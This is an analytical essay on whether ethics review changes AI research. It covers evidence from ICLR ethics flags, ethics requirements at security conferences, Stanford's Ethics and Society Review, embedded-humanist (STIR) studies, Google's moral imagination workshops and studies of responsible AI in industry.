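The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 submissions for which a reviewer had ticked the box for ethics review. The annual number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, while the conference itself grew quickly. Of all the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

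The team searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, for later versions. They searched by surnames and terms from the abstracts as well as by title, because authors often rename a rejected paper or add co-authors. This produced 601 likely matches. After reading each pair, the team kept the 446 that they were confident were the same project.

Four researchers then compared the flagged part of each paper in the two versions. They counted a research change if the authors had altered their methods (such as the data, model or experiments) or their procedures (such as consent, oversight or data access). If the authors had only rewritten their claims or discussion of harms, the researchers classed the change as mainly rhetorical.

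| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Only 76 papers, or 17%, showed a change in the research. The changes included adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or ethics board approval, removing identifying details, and changing who could use the data.

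The researchers also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length, and some made partial concessions that were missing from the later version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Authors benefit from agreeing with reviewers during the discussion, when reviewers can still raise their scores. After a rejection, those reviewers have no further influence, and the reviewers at the next conference may never notice the problem.

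In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised an ethical concern. In at least one of these cases, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did. Its authors could reasonably have concluded that fixing the technical problems was the way to get it accepted.

Three authors agreed to an interview. One said that peer review was "mostly to filter out papers" and that the revisions had mainly added tables and metrics. Another compared peer review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods essentially unchanged. The third had cut all the disputed material and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling, but thought the main criticism was about presentation. Recruiting 5,000 people is a large change to a study, so authors may not be very reliable at distinguishing changes to presentation from changes to research.

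### How much the 17% shows

The 446 papers are only 24% of the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. Some of the other 1,411 projects may have ended because of the flag, which would be the largest change to research, so Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effect. The true number is unknown, but if one in ten of the missing projects had ended that way, the share of flags that changed research would rise from 17% to about 37%. Many of the missing papers may just not have reappeared yet, since 44% of all the flags were on papers submitted to the 2026 conference, whose authors had had only a few months to revise.

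The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Authors whose papers were accepted may have made changes before publication, while the conference still had some influence over them. The 2021 NeurIPS reviews suggest that these authors are at least willing to promise changes. Researchers could compare such promises with the published papers to see whether review works better when authors expect to be accepted.

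Other gaps could make the 17% figure too high. Papers change between submissions for many reasons, and the study has no comparison group of similar papers that weren't flagged. If 10% of unflagged papers also gained a safety evaluation or a consent procedure, the flags would account for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points. In six of the 25 review histories, the researchers were already following the practice in question before the flag, so an improved paper is not always evidence that the review worked.

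A comparison with technical criticism would also help, because authors who resubmit a paper quickly may ignore most reviewer comments, whatever the subject. If they changed their methods after only 20% of technical objections, the 17% figure for ethics flags would suggest that they took ethics almost as seriously as other criticism. If the technical figure were 70%, the researchers' pessimism about ethics flags would be much easier to justify.

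Not every flag calls for a change to the research. An ICLR flag is one reviewer's opinion, and that reviewer may be wrong or may only want the authors to discuss a risk. Most of the NeurIPS ethics reviewers in 2021 asked for additional text. If the ICLR reviewers wanted the same, some of the 153 authors who made mainly rhetorical changes did what they were asked. Nishi and colleagues reply, correctly, that better wording can improve a paper but does not make the research safer. That may be a criticism of what reviewers request as much as of how authors respond.

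The evidence on dropped concessions is more limited than the main count. Nishi and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 authors dropped a concession, and they chose the 25 to cover different kinds of case, so the proportions would not represent all flagged papers anyway. Only three of the 25 authors they invited to an interview accepted, too few to establish what authors generally think. Incentives are a plausible explanation, but some authors may have dropped a concession because they had never agreed with the criticism and had conceded only out of politeness.

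Even a perfect study of flagged papers would miss researchers who changed their plans before submitting because they expected an ethics review, such as a student who avoided a withdrawn dataset. The study is therefore good evidence that rejected papers usually come back with the disputed methods unchanged, but weaker evidence about the total effect of ethics review.

### Security and privacy conferences

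Computer security researchers have had similar difficulties, under stricter rules. Some of their experiments can harm people directly, for example when they probe live systems or publish a weakness that criminals can use. In one case, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without asking its developers for consent. A leading conference accepted their paper on the experiment in 2021, and the controversy encouraged several conferences to set up ethics committees.

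Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied the field's four leading conferences by analysing 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms and interviewing 20 researchers. Half of the interviewees were senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a conference or its ethics committee. One of the four conferences, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory for every paper in 2025 and allowed an extra page for it. In the first round it rejected more than 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing.

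More than half of interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One recalled thinking more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference, and now uses that reflection as a starting point for new papers. Comparing two versions of one paper would miss this benefit. But two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher warned that strict enforcement might encourage minimal compliance, much as complicated password rules lead people to reuse passwords.

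The interviews support Nishi and colleagues' account of how a concern gets lost. One interviewee had seen one leading conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds. Interviewees also complained that ethics committees see a study only after researchers have carried it out. At that stage a committee can still make authors report a weakness to the manufacturer before publication, but it cannot undo any mistreatment of participants.

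Hantke and colleagues studied opinions and did not measure whether anyone's research had changed. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed, so the share who found the sections useful may be higher among interviewees than in the whole field. Nearly all the interviewees, including those who disliked the compulsory sections, wanted conferences to keep the right to reject unethical work. A former chair argued that without any rejections, people inclined to act unethically would have no incentive to stop. That argument fits the earlier finding that workplace codes seem to make a difference mainly where organisations enforce them.

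### Disclosing earlier flags and reviewing sooner

Nishi and colleagues recommend above all that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, including its category and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference could then examine the concern without passing on the old reviews, the scores or the name of the earlier conference to the people judging the paper.

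This proposal would directly address the loss of information between conferences. It would be compatible with anonymous review because only the ethics reviewer would learn about the flag. The main reviewers, whom NeurIPS tells not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, could still judge the paper without knowing its history. NeurIPS also reserves the right to tell related conferences who has violated its code, which already goes much further than passing on a category.

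Under the proposal, a mistaken flag by one reviewer could follow a paper for years, so authors would need a way to have it removed once an ethics reviewer had found nothing wrong. Some reviewers might hesitate to raise a minor concern if they knew it would have lasting consequences. The proposal also depends on authors being honest. Anyone can check a paper's history at ICLR, but authors could hide a flag raised at NeurIPS or ICML, where most rejected papers stay private. If only one conference adopted the rule, authors with something to hide could submit elsewhere.

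NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each. At that rate, ICLR would need at least 220 people to give each of its 1,100 flagged papers from 2026 one ethics review. Conferences could reduce that number by having someone discard the obviously mistaken flags first. They could also make acceptance conditional more often, so that someone has to check whether authors kept their promises. Conditional acceptance would not help with rejected papers, but it needs no agreement between conferences.

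The researchers' other main proposal is an ethics review before authors can submit a full paper. It would cover data collection and experimental design while both are still easy to change. This follows the reasoning behind anticipation in responsible innovation, and it would address a weakness that appears in almost every study of these reviews, that they come after the research is done. A team that has already collected a million photographs without consent has a strong reason to defend the decision, though it might have readily accepted a different plan a year earlier.

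Experience in security research suggests that a voluntary service would not be enough. Two senior interviewees told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had offered authors early advice on ethics. It closed because few people used it and because the authors who most needed advice often did not realise their work raised an ethical question. A compulsory review would reach those authors, but NeurIPS alone received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, and many teams don't know a year ahead where they will submit. A few screening questions could limit the full review to projects that involve personal data, experiments on people or an obvious danger of misuse.

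Conferences could test early review before requiring it. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process, including one in 2026 on reviewers' use of language models. It could offer early advice to a random half of the teams that volunteer, then have assessors compare the papers without knowing which teams received it. This trial would supply the comparison group that the ICLR study lacks, although volunteers may be more open to advice than other researchers. Funders could go further than conferences because they deal with researchers before the work begins and can withhold funding until a review is complete.

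## Whether funding conditions, embedded ethicists and workshops change research

Funders, visiting social scientists and workshop leaders can reach researchers before they collect data or choose methods. Several organisations have tried this, and the evidence that it works varies in strength.

Suppose someone had asked the developers of the health-care software early on whether cost was a fair measure of need. If the developers said a year later that the question had influenced them, that would be a self-reported change. It would be an observed change if an outsider compared the first plan with the finished product and found that the software now predicted illness instead of cost. Neither would prove that sicker patients were getting more care. Someone would have to check who joined the programme to establish that.

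### Stanford's condition on grants

At American universities, institutional review boards must approve most experiments on people. Under federal rules, these boards should protect the people in a study but not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its results. Training a model on existing data often doesn't count as research on human subjects, so many boards don't review it.

In 2020, Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed and ran the review, working with a grant programme at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and describe its first year in *ESR* (2021).

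Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their proposal. It describes the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Applicants then propose principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own project applies them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to mention a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

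HAI first uses merit to choose the proposals it wants to fund, then sends only those to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They comment on it and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must reply. It can recommend against funding a team that never gives a satisfactory answer. HAI makes the final decision and releases no money until the review is complete.

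According to Stanford University's web page *Ethics & Society Review*, the scheme's panel takes one to two weeks to give feedback. Researchers' replies, including any promises they make, are added to their original statement.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the seed grants (29%) to respond at least once, and eventually supported all 41 proposals.

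One of the large projects was developing AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whose data the models would learn from. It also warned that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep engaged and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher was in the room, to test them with diverse groups of students, and to consult experts on educational equity throughout.

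Another team wanted to measure stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but did little more than promise to take privacy seriously. After a meeting and a further exchange, the researchers promised to explain their privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This is a weaker safeguard than the tutoring team's, because an employer could copy the technology and leave out the protections.

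### How many projects the review changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, but its percentages fit 26, which would make 58% about 15 people.

The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for this figure. The interval is wide because the survey was small. It accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that researchers from the other twelve projects didn't respond because they found the review less useful.

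Among researchers the panel had asked to respond, 67% reported an influence, not much higher than the overall figure. Writing the statement may therefore account for some of the influence. One engineer recalled that the team had not wanted to embarrass itself in front of the panel, so it spent two hours thinking of "bad ways of using this technology".

The interviews were a stricter test because interviewers asked researchers to name concrete changes. Four of the 16 could name one. One team, which studied well-being in buildings, was planning to make privacy its leading research question, with well-being as one application. Another had changed how it worked with local experts. Six more researchers expected the review to shape their projects but were too early in their work to say how. Five saw no change. The remaining researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already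 collected, so even a review before funding came too late for that team.

A quarter of the interviewees could therefore name a change, while 58% of survey respondents reported an influence. The two figures are compatible, since a review can influence a design by making researchers more confident in it. But the lower figure better indicates how often the review had changed research by then.

Neither figure has a comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how researchers had approached ethics before the review, and that a few had applied to this programme because of the review. Researchers may also have wanted to please colleagues who had a say over their funding, though the team reduced this risk by using interviewers from outside the review and the grant programme.

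The evidence that the panel raised new issues is stronger, because it comes from documents. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised an issue that the researchers had left out of their statement. This fits earlier evidence, cited in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, that researchers are generally poor at spotting ethics issues in their own work. Stanford's applicants most often discussed whether their data or participants were representative, while the panel most often added possible harms to particular groups.

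Some researchers objected. One engineer, who had to respond to the panel more than once, called the last round "busy work" because the questions were not going to change the design. Others, mostly engineers, were wary of letting the panel block projects over harms that might never happen. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still seek money elsewhere. That is a reasonable defence of a single grant programme, but it would be much weaker if most funders adopted the same condition, as the review's organisers would like.

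### Stanford's later results

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million in grants. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these figures in a letter urging the US National Science Foundation to ask its applicants about potential harms. Bias was a risk in 80% of the HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%.

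These figures describe the risks that researchers and panellists identified. The letter has no new figure for how many projects changed, so the first-year survey is still the main evidence on that.

The letter describes one project in which the review had a lasting effect. A team was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While using the examples in the statement's instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons, a danger that Urbina and colleagues had demonstrated with their own software. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged the researchers to do more, and they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists. They decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily went back to the panel for help. The review's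 organisers then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The researchers took the danger seriously, and their questions led to guidance that other teams could use. But it is unclear from the letter whether they changed the tool itself.

### A social scientist in the laboratory

Stanford's panel usually deals with a project once, at the beginning. In socio-technical integration research (STIR), a social scientist or philosopher joins a research group for several weeks and asks its members about their decisions as they make them. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn used the method in a large German research project during the pandemic (*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, 2026).

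The visitor, called an embedded humanist, interviews each participant, meets them once a week for twelve weeks, and then repeats the interview with the same questions. Each weekly conversation is about a decision that the participant will soon have to make, and covers four topics:

- the opportunity, which is the decision itself
- the considerations that bear on it
- the alternatives
- the outcomes, meaning the option the participant will probably choose and what might follow from it

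For example, a researcher building a hate speech detector might be deciding who will label the posts. At first the researcher mentions only cost and speed. The humanist asks who else the labels will affect, and the researcher remembers that people outside a targeted group may not recognise some of the insults used against it. Hiring members of that group to label posts becomes an option. The humanist may ask questions like this but must not recommend an answer. At the end of each session, participants check the humanist's interpretation of what they said.

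The humanist looks for a sequence of changes that Fisher and his colleagues call midstream modulation, because it happens after a project has started but before there is a finished product. In the first stage, a social factor influences the researcher's work without the researcher noticing. In the second, the researcher becomes aware of this influence. In the third, the researcher deliberately does something differently.

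Yaddanapudi and colleagues recruited five early-career researchers in virology, physics and engineering. One dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The humanist, a public health researcher, visited each participant once but held most participants' later sessions by video.

All four participants came to see more people as having a stake in their work. One, whose research was relevant to air purifiers, at first mentioned only project partners and companies but later included anyone who uses public spaces. The same participant started to redistribute project money within the research group. Another recognised that a product's cost would affect who could use it and began looking for ways to make it more cost-effective. These last two changes are the most concrete in the study, but Yaddanapudi and colleagues describe them only briefly.

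Yaddanapudi and colleagues give much more detail about a participant who had regarded talking to the public as time lost from the laboratory. By the twelfth week, this participant found public engagement encouraging and planned to present results at the institute's open day. They classify this change as deliberate modulation, the third stage, but the presentation was still only a plan. Members of the public had also made very kind comments to the participant in the meantime, which might have been enough to change the participant's mind without the weekly conversations.

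The method has an advantage over Stanford's survey because the humanist records changes week by week instead of relying on people's memories months later. Its main weakness is that the same person asks the questions and interprets the answers. Checking the interpretation with participants helps correct misunderstandings, but participants can't know how they would have changed without the sessions. There was no comparison group, and during a pandemic many scientists were probably thinking more about the public anyway. Yaddanapudi and colleagues conclude, with suitable caution, that the sessions documented changes and "in some cases stimulated" them.

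They mention that researchers have used the method in fields from nanotechnology to AI, but give no results from an AI group. One reason it might suit AI is that there would be plenty of decisions to discuss. An AI researcher can choose a dataset on Monday and have a trained model by Friday, whereas a virologist may plan an experiment months ahead. But AI researchers would also have acted on many of those decisions before the next session.

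The time required would be a bigger obstacle. Twelve sessions with each of four people make 48 conversations, plus the interviews, and large AI conferences receive thousands of papers a year. One way to reach more people is to train members of research groups to ask the questions themselves, as Mareike Smolka and Stefan Böschen did in 2023. These members would know the work better than a visitor but might share their group's assumptions.

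### Google's moral imagination workshops

Google has tried a shorter method on a larger scale. Between 2019 and 2025, a team there ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people who worked on its products and research. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses how these workshops succeed or fail. All seven authors worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, during the research. Three still do, and own shares in the parent company. The authors are therefore assessing their own method and, in part, their own employer.

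Teams volunteer for a workshop that lasts a day or two. The facilitators ask about the team's project, then write a story set in a future where the technology raises ethical problems. Participants play the parts of users, regulators, affected communities and people who want to misuse the product. They discuss which values are at stake and what they are responsible for. Finally, they write "responsibility objectives", which commit the team to a particular investigation, design change or review. These objectives are meant to go into the same planning documents as the team's other goals.

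Lange and colleagues think that such workshops depend on epistemic trust, by which they mean how far participants regard a workshop, its facilitators and its content as credible and worth taking seriously. In their model, a well-designed workshop earns trust, people who trust it take part properly, and taking part properly leads to better reasoning and action. They divide trust into five dimensions, and list 24 ways in which a workshop can lose it:

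- Relevance: participants see a connection with their own work. A story set too far in the future can lose it, because engineers no longer recognise their product.
- Inclusivity: everyone can speak and disagree. This fails when a senior manager dominates and junior staff defer.
- Agency: participants treat ethical questions as theirs to answer. It is missing when they say that "legal would need to weigh in".
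- Authority: the facilitators are credible. In one workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed the team's system, and several people visibly withdrew.
- Alignment: participants see ethics as part of doing their work well. Teams close to a launch tended to postpone it.

Twenty of the failures each fall within one dimension, and the other four come from conflicts between dimensions. For instance, a facilitator who talks like an engineer may be more credible but may also accept the engineers' assumptions too readily.

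The list is based on facilitators' notes, workshop documents, interviews and Lange's observation of ten workshops. These are good evidence of what can go wrong in workshops and how to fix it. When a manager presented the ethical questions as justifications for decisions he had already made, the facilitators asked everyone to write down their answers before speaking. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged him.

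The paper by Lange and colleagues is much weaker evidence of what happened after the workshops. They did not formally evaluate outcomes, and they followed up with teams only where possible. They report that teams that put their objectives into planning documents kept paying attention to them, while workshops that ended in a general discussion usually had little lasting effect. But teams that already cared more about ethics may also have been more likely to write the objectives down. No team is known to have changed or dropped a product after any of the five workshops described in detail. One team's objectives were eventually shelved after a corporate restructuring, though a presentation and an internal website kept the discussion going.

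In theory, trust leads to follow-up action, but Lange and colleagues list such action as one sign of alignment, which is a dimension of trust. Measured this way, trust would be bound to correlate with action, whether or not it caused any. A better test would measure trust on the day of the workshop, perhaps with a short questionnaire, and have someone else check months later what each team had done.

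Engineers may trust a workshop because nobody in it asks whether they should be building the product at all, so high trust is not always a good sign. Lange and colleagues recognise that aligning with a team's goals can end up legitimising those goals, and that facilitators employed by the same company cannot resolve conflicts between profit and social values. They conclude that trust is necessary for responsible innovation but not sufficient.

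### Voluntary or compulsory

Google's team made its workshops voluntary because people tend to become defensive when they feel ethics has been imposed on them. The most hostile participants had often just been through a compulsory ethics course or review. But the teams least interested in ethics may never come, and Lange and colleagues have no data on teams that stayed away.

Researchers must go through Stanford's review to get funding, and all those who answered the survey were willing to do so again. But among those whom the panel had not asked to respond, 37% would go through it again only if required. These researchers would probably not have used a voluntary service, just as few people used the advice service for security researchers.

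Researchers can also come to trust a review that is compulsory. The panel asked a group of earth scientists how they would share their sea-level findings with nearby indigenous communities. The scientists explained that living near an ice sheet does not make a community's sea level change more, and the panel accepted this and dropped the question. One of the scientists said afterwards that it had felt like dealing with "real people" instead of filling in a form. This supports Lange and colleagues' view that credibility matters, but suggests that a compulsory review can earn it too.

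### What is known about industry practice

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) extends beyond Google. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in industry carry out "responsible AI", which covers work on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of this kind.

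They found that practitioners were more aware of responsible AI, that work on it had become more professional and routine, and that companies were using toolkits, guidelines and documentation more. But practitioners often still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not suit the product or stage of development. More companies were consulting users and outside experts, though they often found this difficult.

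Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two included a controlled experiment. Interviews can help explain why engineers ignore a toolkit, but they can't show whether the toolkit makes products less harmful. Most of the evidence also comes from a few countries. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

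Deng and colleagues want researchers to spend less time cataloguing known problems and more time testing solutions in real organisations over longer periods. Experience with funding conditions, embedded ethicists and workshops supports that advice, since their organisers have learned a good deal about how to run them but much less about what they achieve.

### Concerns that get lost on the way

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in the University of Bath study *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that much of this research misdescribes the problem as a gap between ethical principles and practice. Many proposals try to close that gap by making developers more aware or checking that they comply. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, commercial developers and people who support survivors. Nearly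 everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, so a lack of good intentions is unlikely to explain ethical failures.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's professions and institutions influence which problems they recognise as ethical. Someone from law enforcement may think first about detection and evidence, while someone from a support organisation may think first about a survivor's safety. For a concern to affect a system, people must notice it, judge it important, be able to act on it, and build their response into the software or the rules for using it. A concern can be narrowed, postponed or lost at any of these points, even among people with strong ethical commitments.

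They mention that features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing the wrong features could therefore expose sex workers to surveillance or a police investigation, even though the choice looks like a technical decision about accuracy.

Developers who see this as a question of accuracy may leave it out of an ethics statement, just as the makers of the health-care software probably saw predicting cost as a purely technical choice. STIR may catch such problems better because it starts from ordinary decisions and doesn't require anyone to recognise them as ethical beforehand. Stanford's panel has the separate advantage of including people from other disciplines, who may notice what the researchers have missed.

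The Bath study had only 14 participants, 11 of whom came through professional contacts or referrals, and it relies on their own accounts of their decisions. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose people from very different organisations and don't treat them as typical of their professions, so the study is more useful for explaining how concerns get lost than for estimating how often they do.

Buhmann and Fieseler recommend institutions that would bring the knowledge of affected communities into design. Funding conditions, embedded ethicists and workshops do not reliably do this. Stanford's reviewers are academics and university staff, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation. At Google, employees play the part of affected people, but an engineer playing a refugee can draw only on what they already know about refugees. A STIR humanist asks scientists to think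 about the public but does not bring members of the public into the discussion. The interventions therefore promote reflexivity more than inclusion, and they cannot replace the deliberation that Buhmann and Fieseler propose.

### Comparing the evidence

| Intervention | What participants reported | What others recorded | Effects on people outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | 58% of survey respondents said it had influenced their design | Written commitments, such as designing AI tutors for use with a teacher present | Not measured |
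| STIR in the COVID-19 project | Greater awareness of the people their research affected | An effort to cut a product's cost and a redistribution of funds, recorded by the humanist | Not measured |
| Google's workshops | Some teams found the discussions useful, while others resisted | Objectives in some teams' planning documents | Not measured |

Stanford's 58% for its review is not directly comparable with the results of ethics flags at ICLR, where 17% of the papers that researchers traced showed a research change. Stanford's figure is self-reported, whereas the ICLR figure counts observed changes. Early review may still be more effective, but nobody has measured both in the same way.

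No randomised study has tested funding conditions, embedded ethicists or workshops. The experiment that found no effect of the ACM Code assigned people at random, but it measured only their intentions. A convincing study would use random assignment and measure what researchers did.

Stanford already has the researchers' promises in writing, so it could begin by having someone from outside the university compare each promise with the project's later papers, data and code. This would take a few weeks and would show how many promises researchers had kept, but not how many of those they would have kept anyway.

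HAI could find that out with the same kind of trial that NeurIPS could use to test early advice. It would send the riskiest proposals to the panel as usual and give panel feedback to a random half of the rest. If the feedback raised the share of changed projects from 20% to 40%, a trial with about 160 proposals would have a good chance of detecting the increase. Stanford took several years to review that many, so running the trial jointly across several universities would make sense.

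Effects on people are harder to measure, because many research projects never lead to anything the public uses, and those that do may take years. Stanford's tutoring project would be a good place to start, because the team planned to try its systems in schools. Researchers could check whether the students most likely to drop out learned as much from the tutors as other students did, which was one of the panel's main worries.
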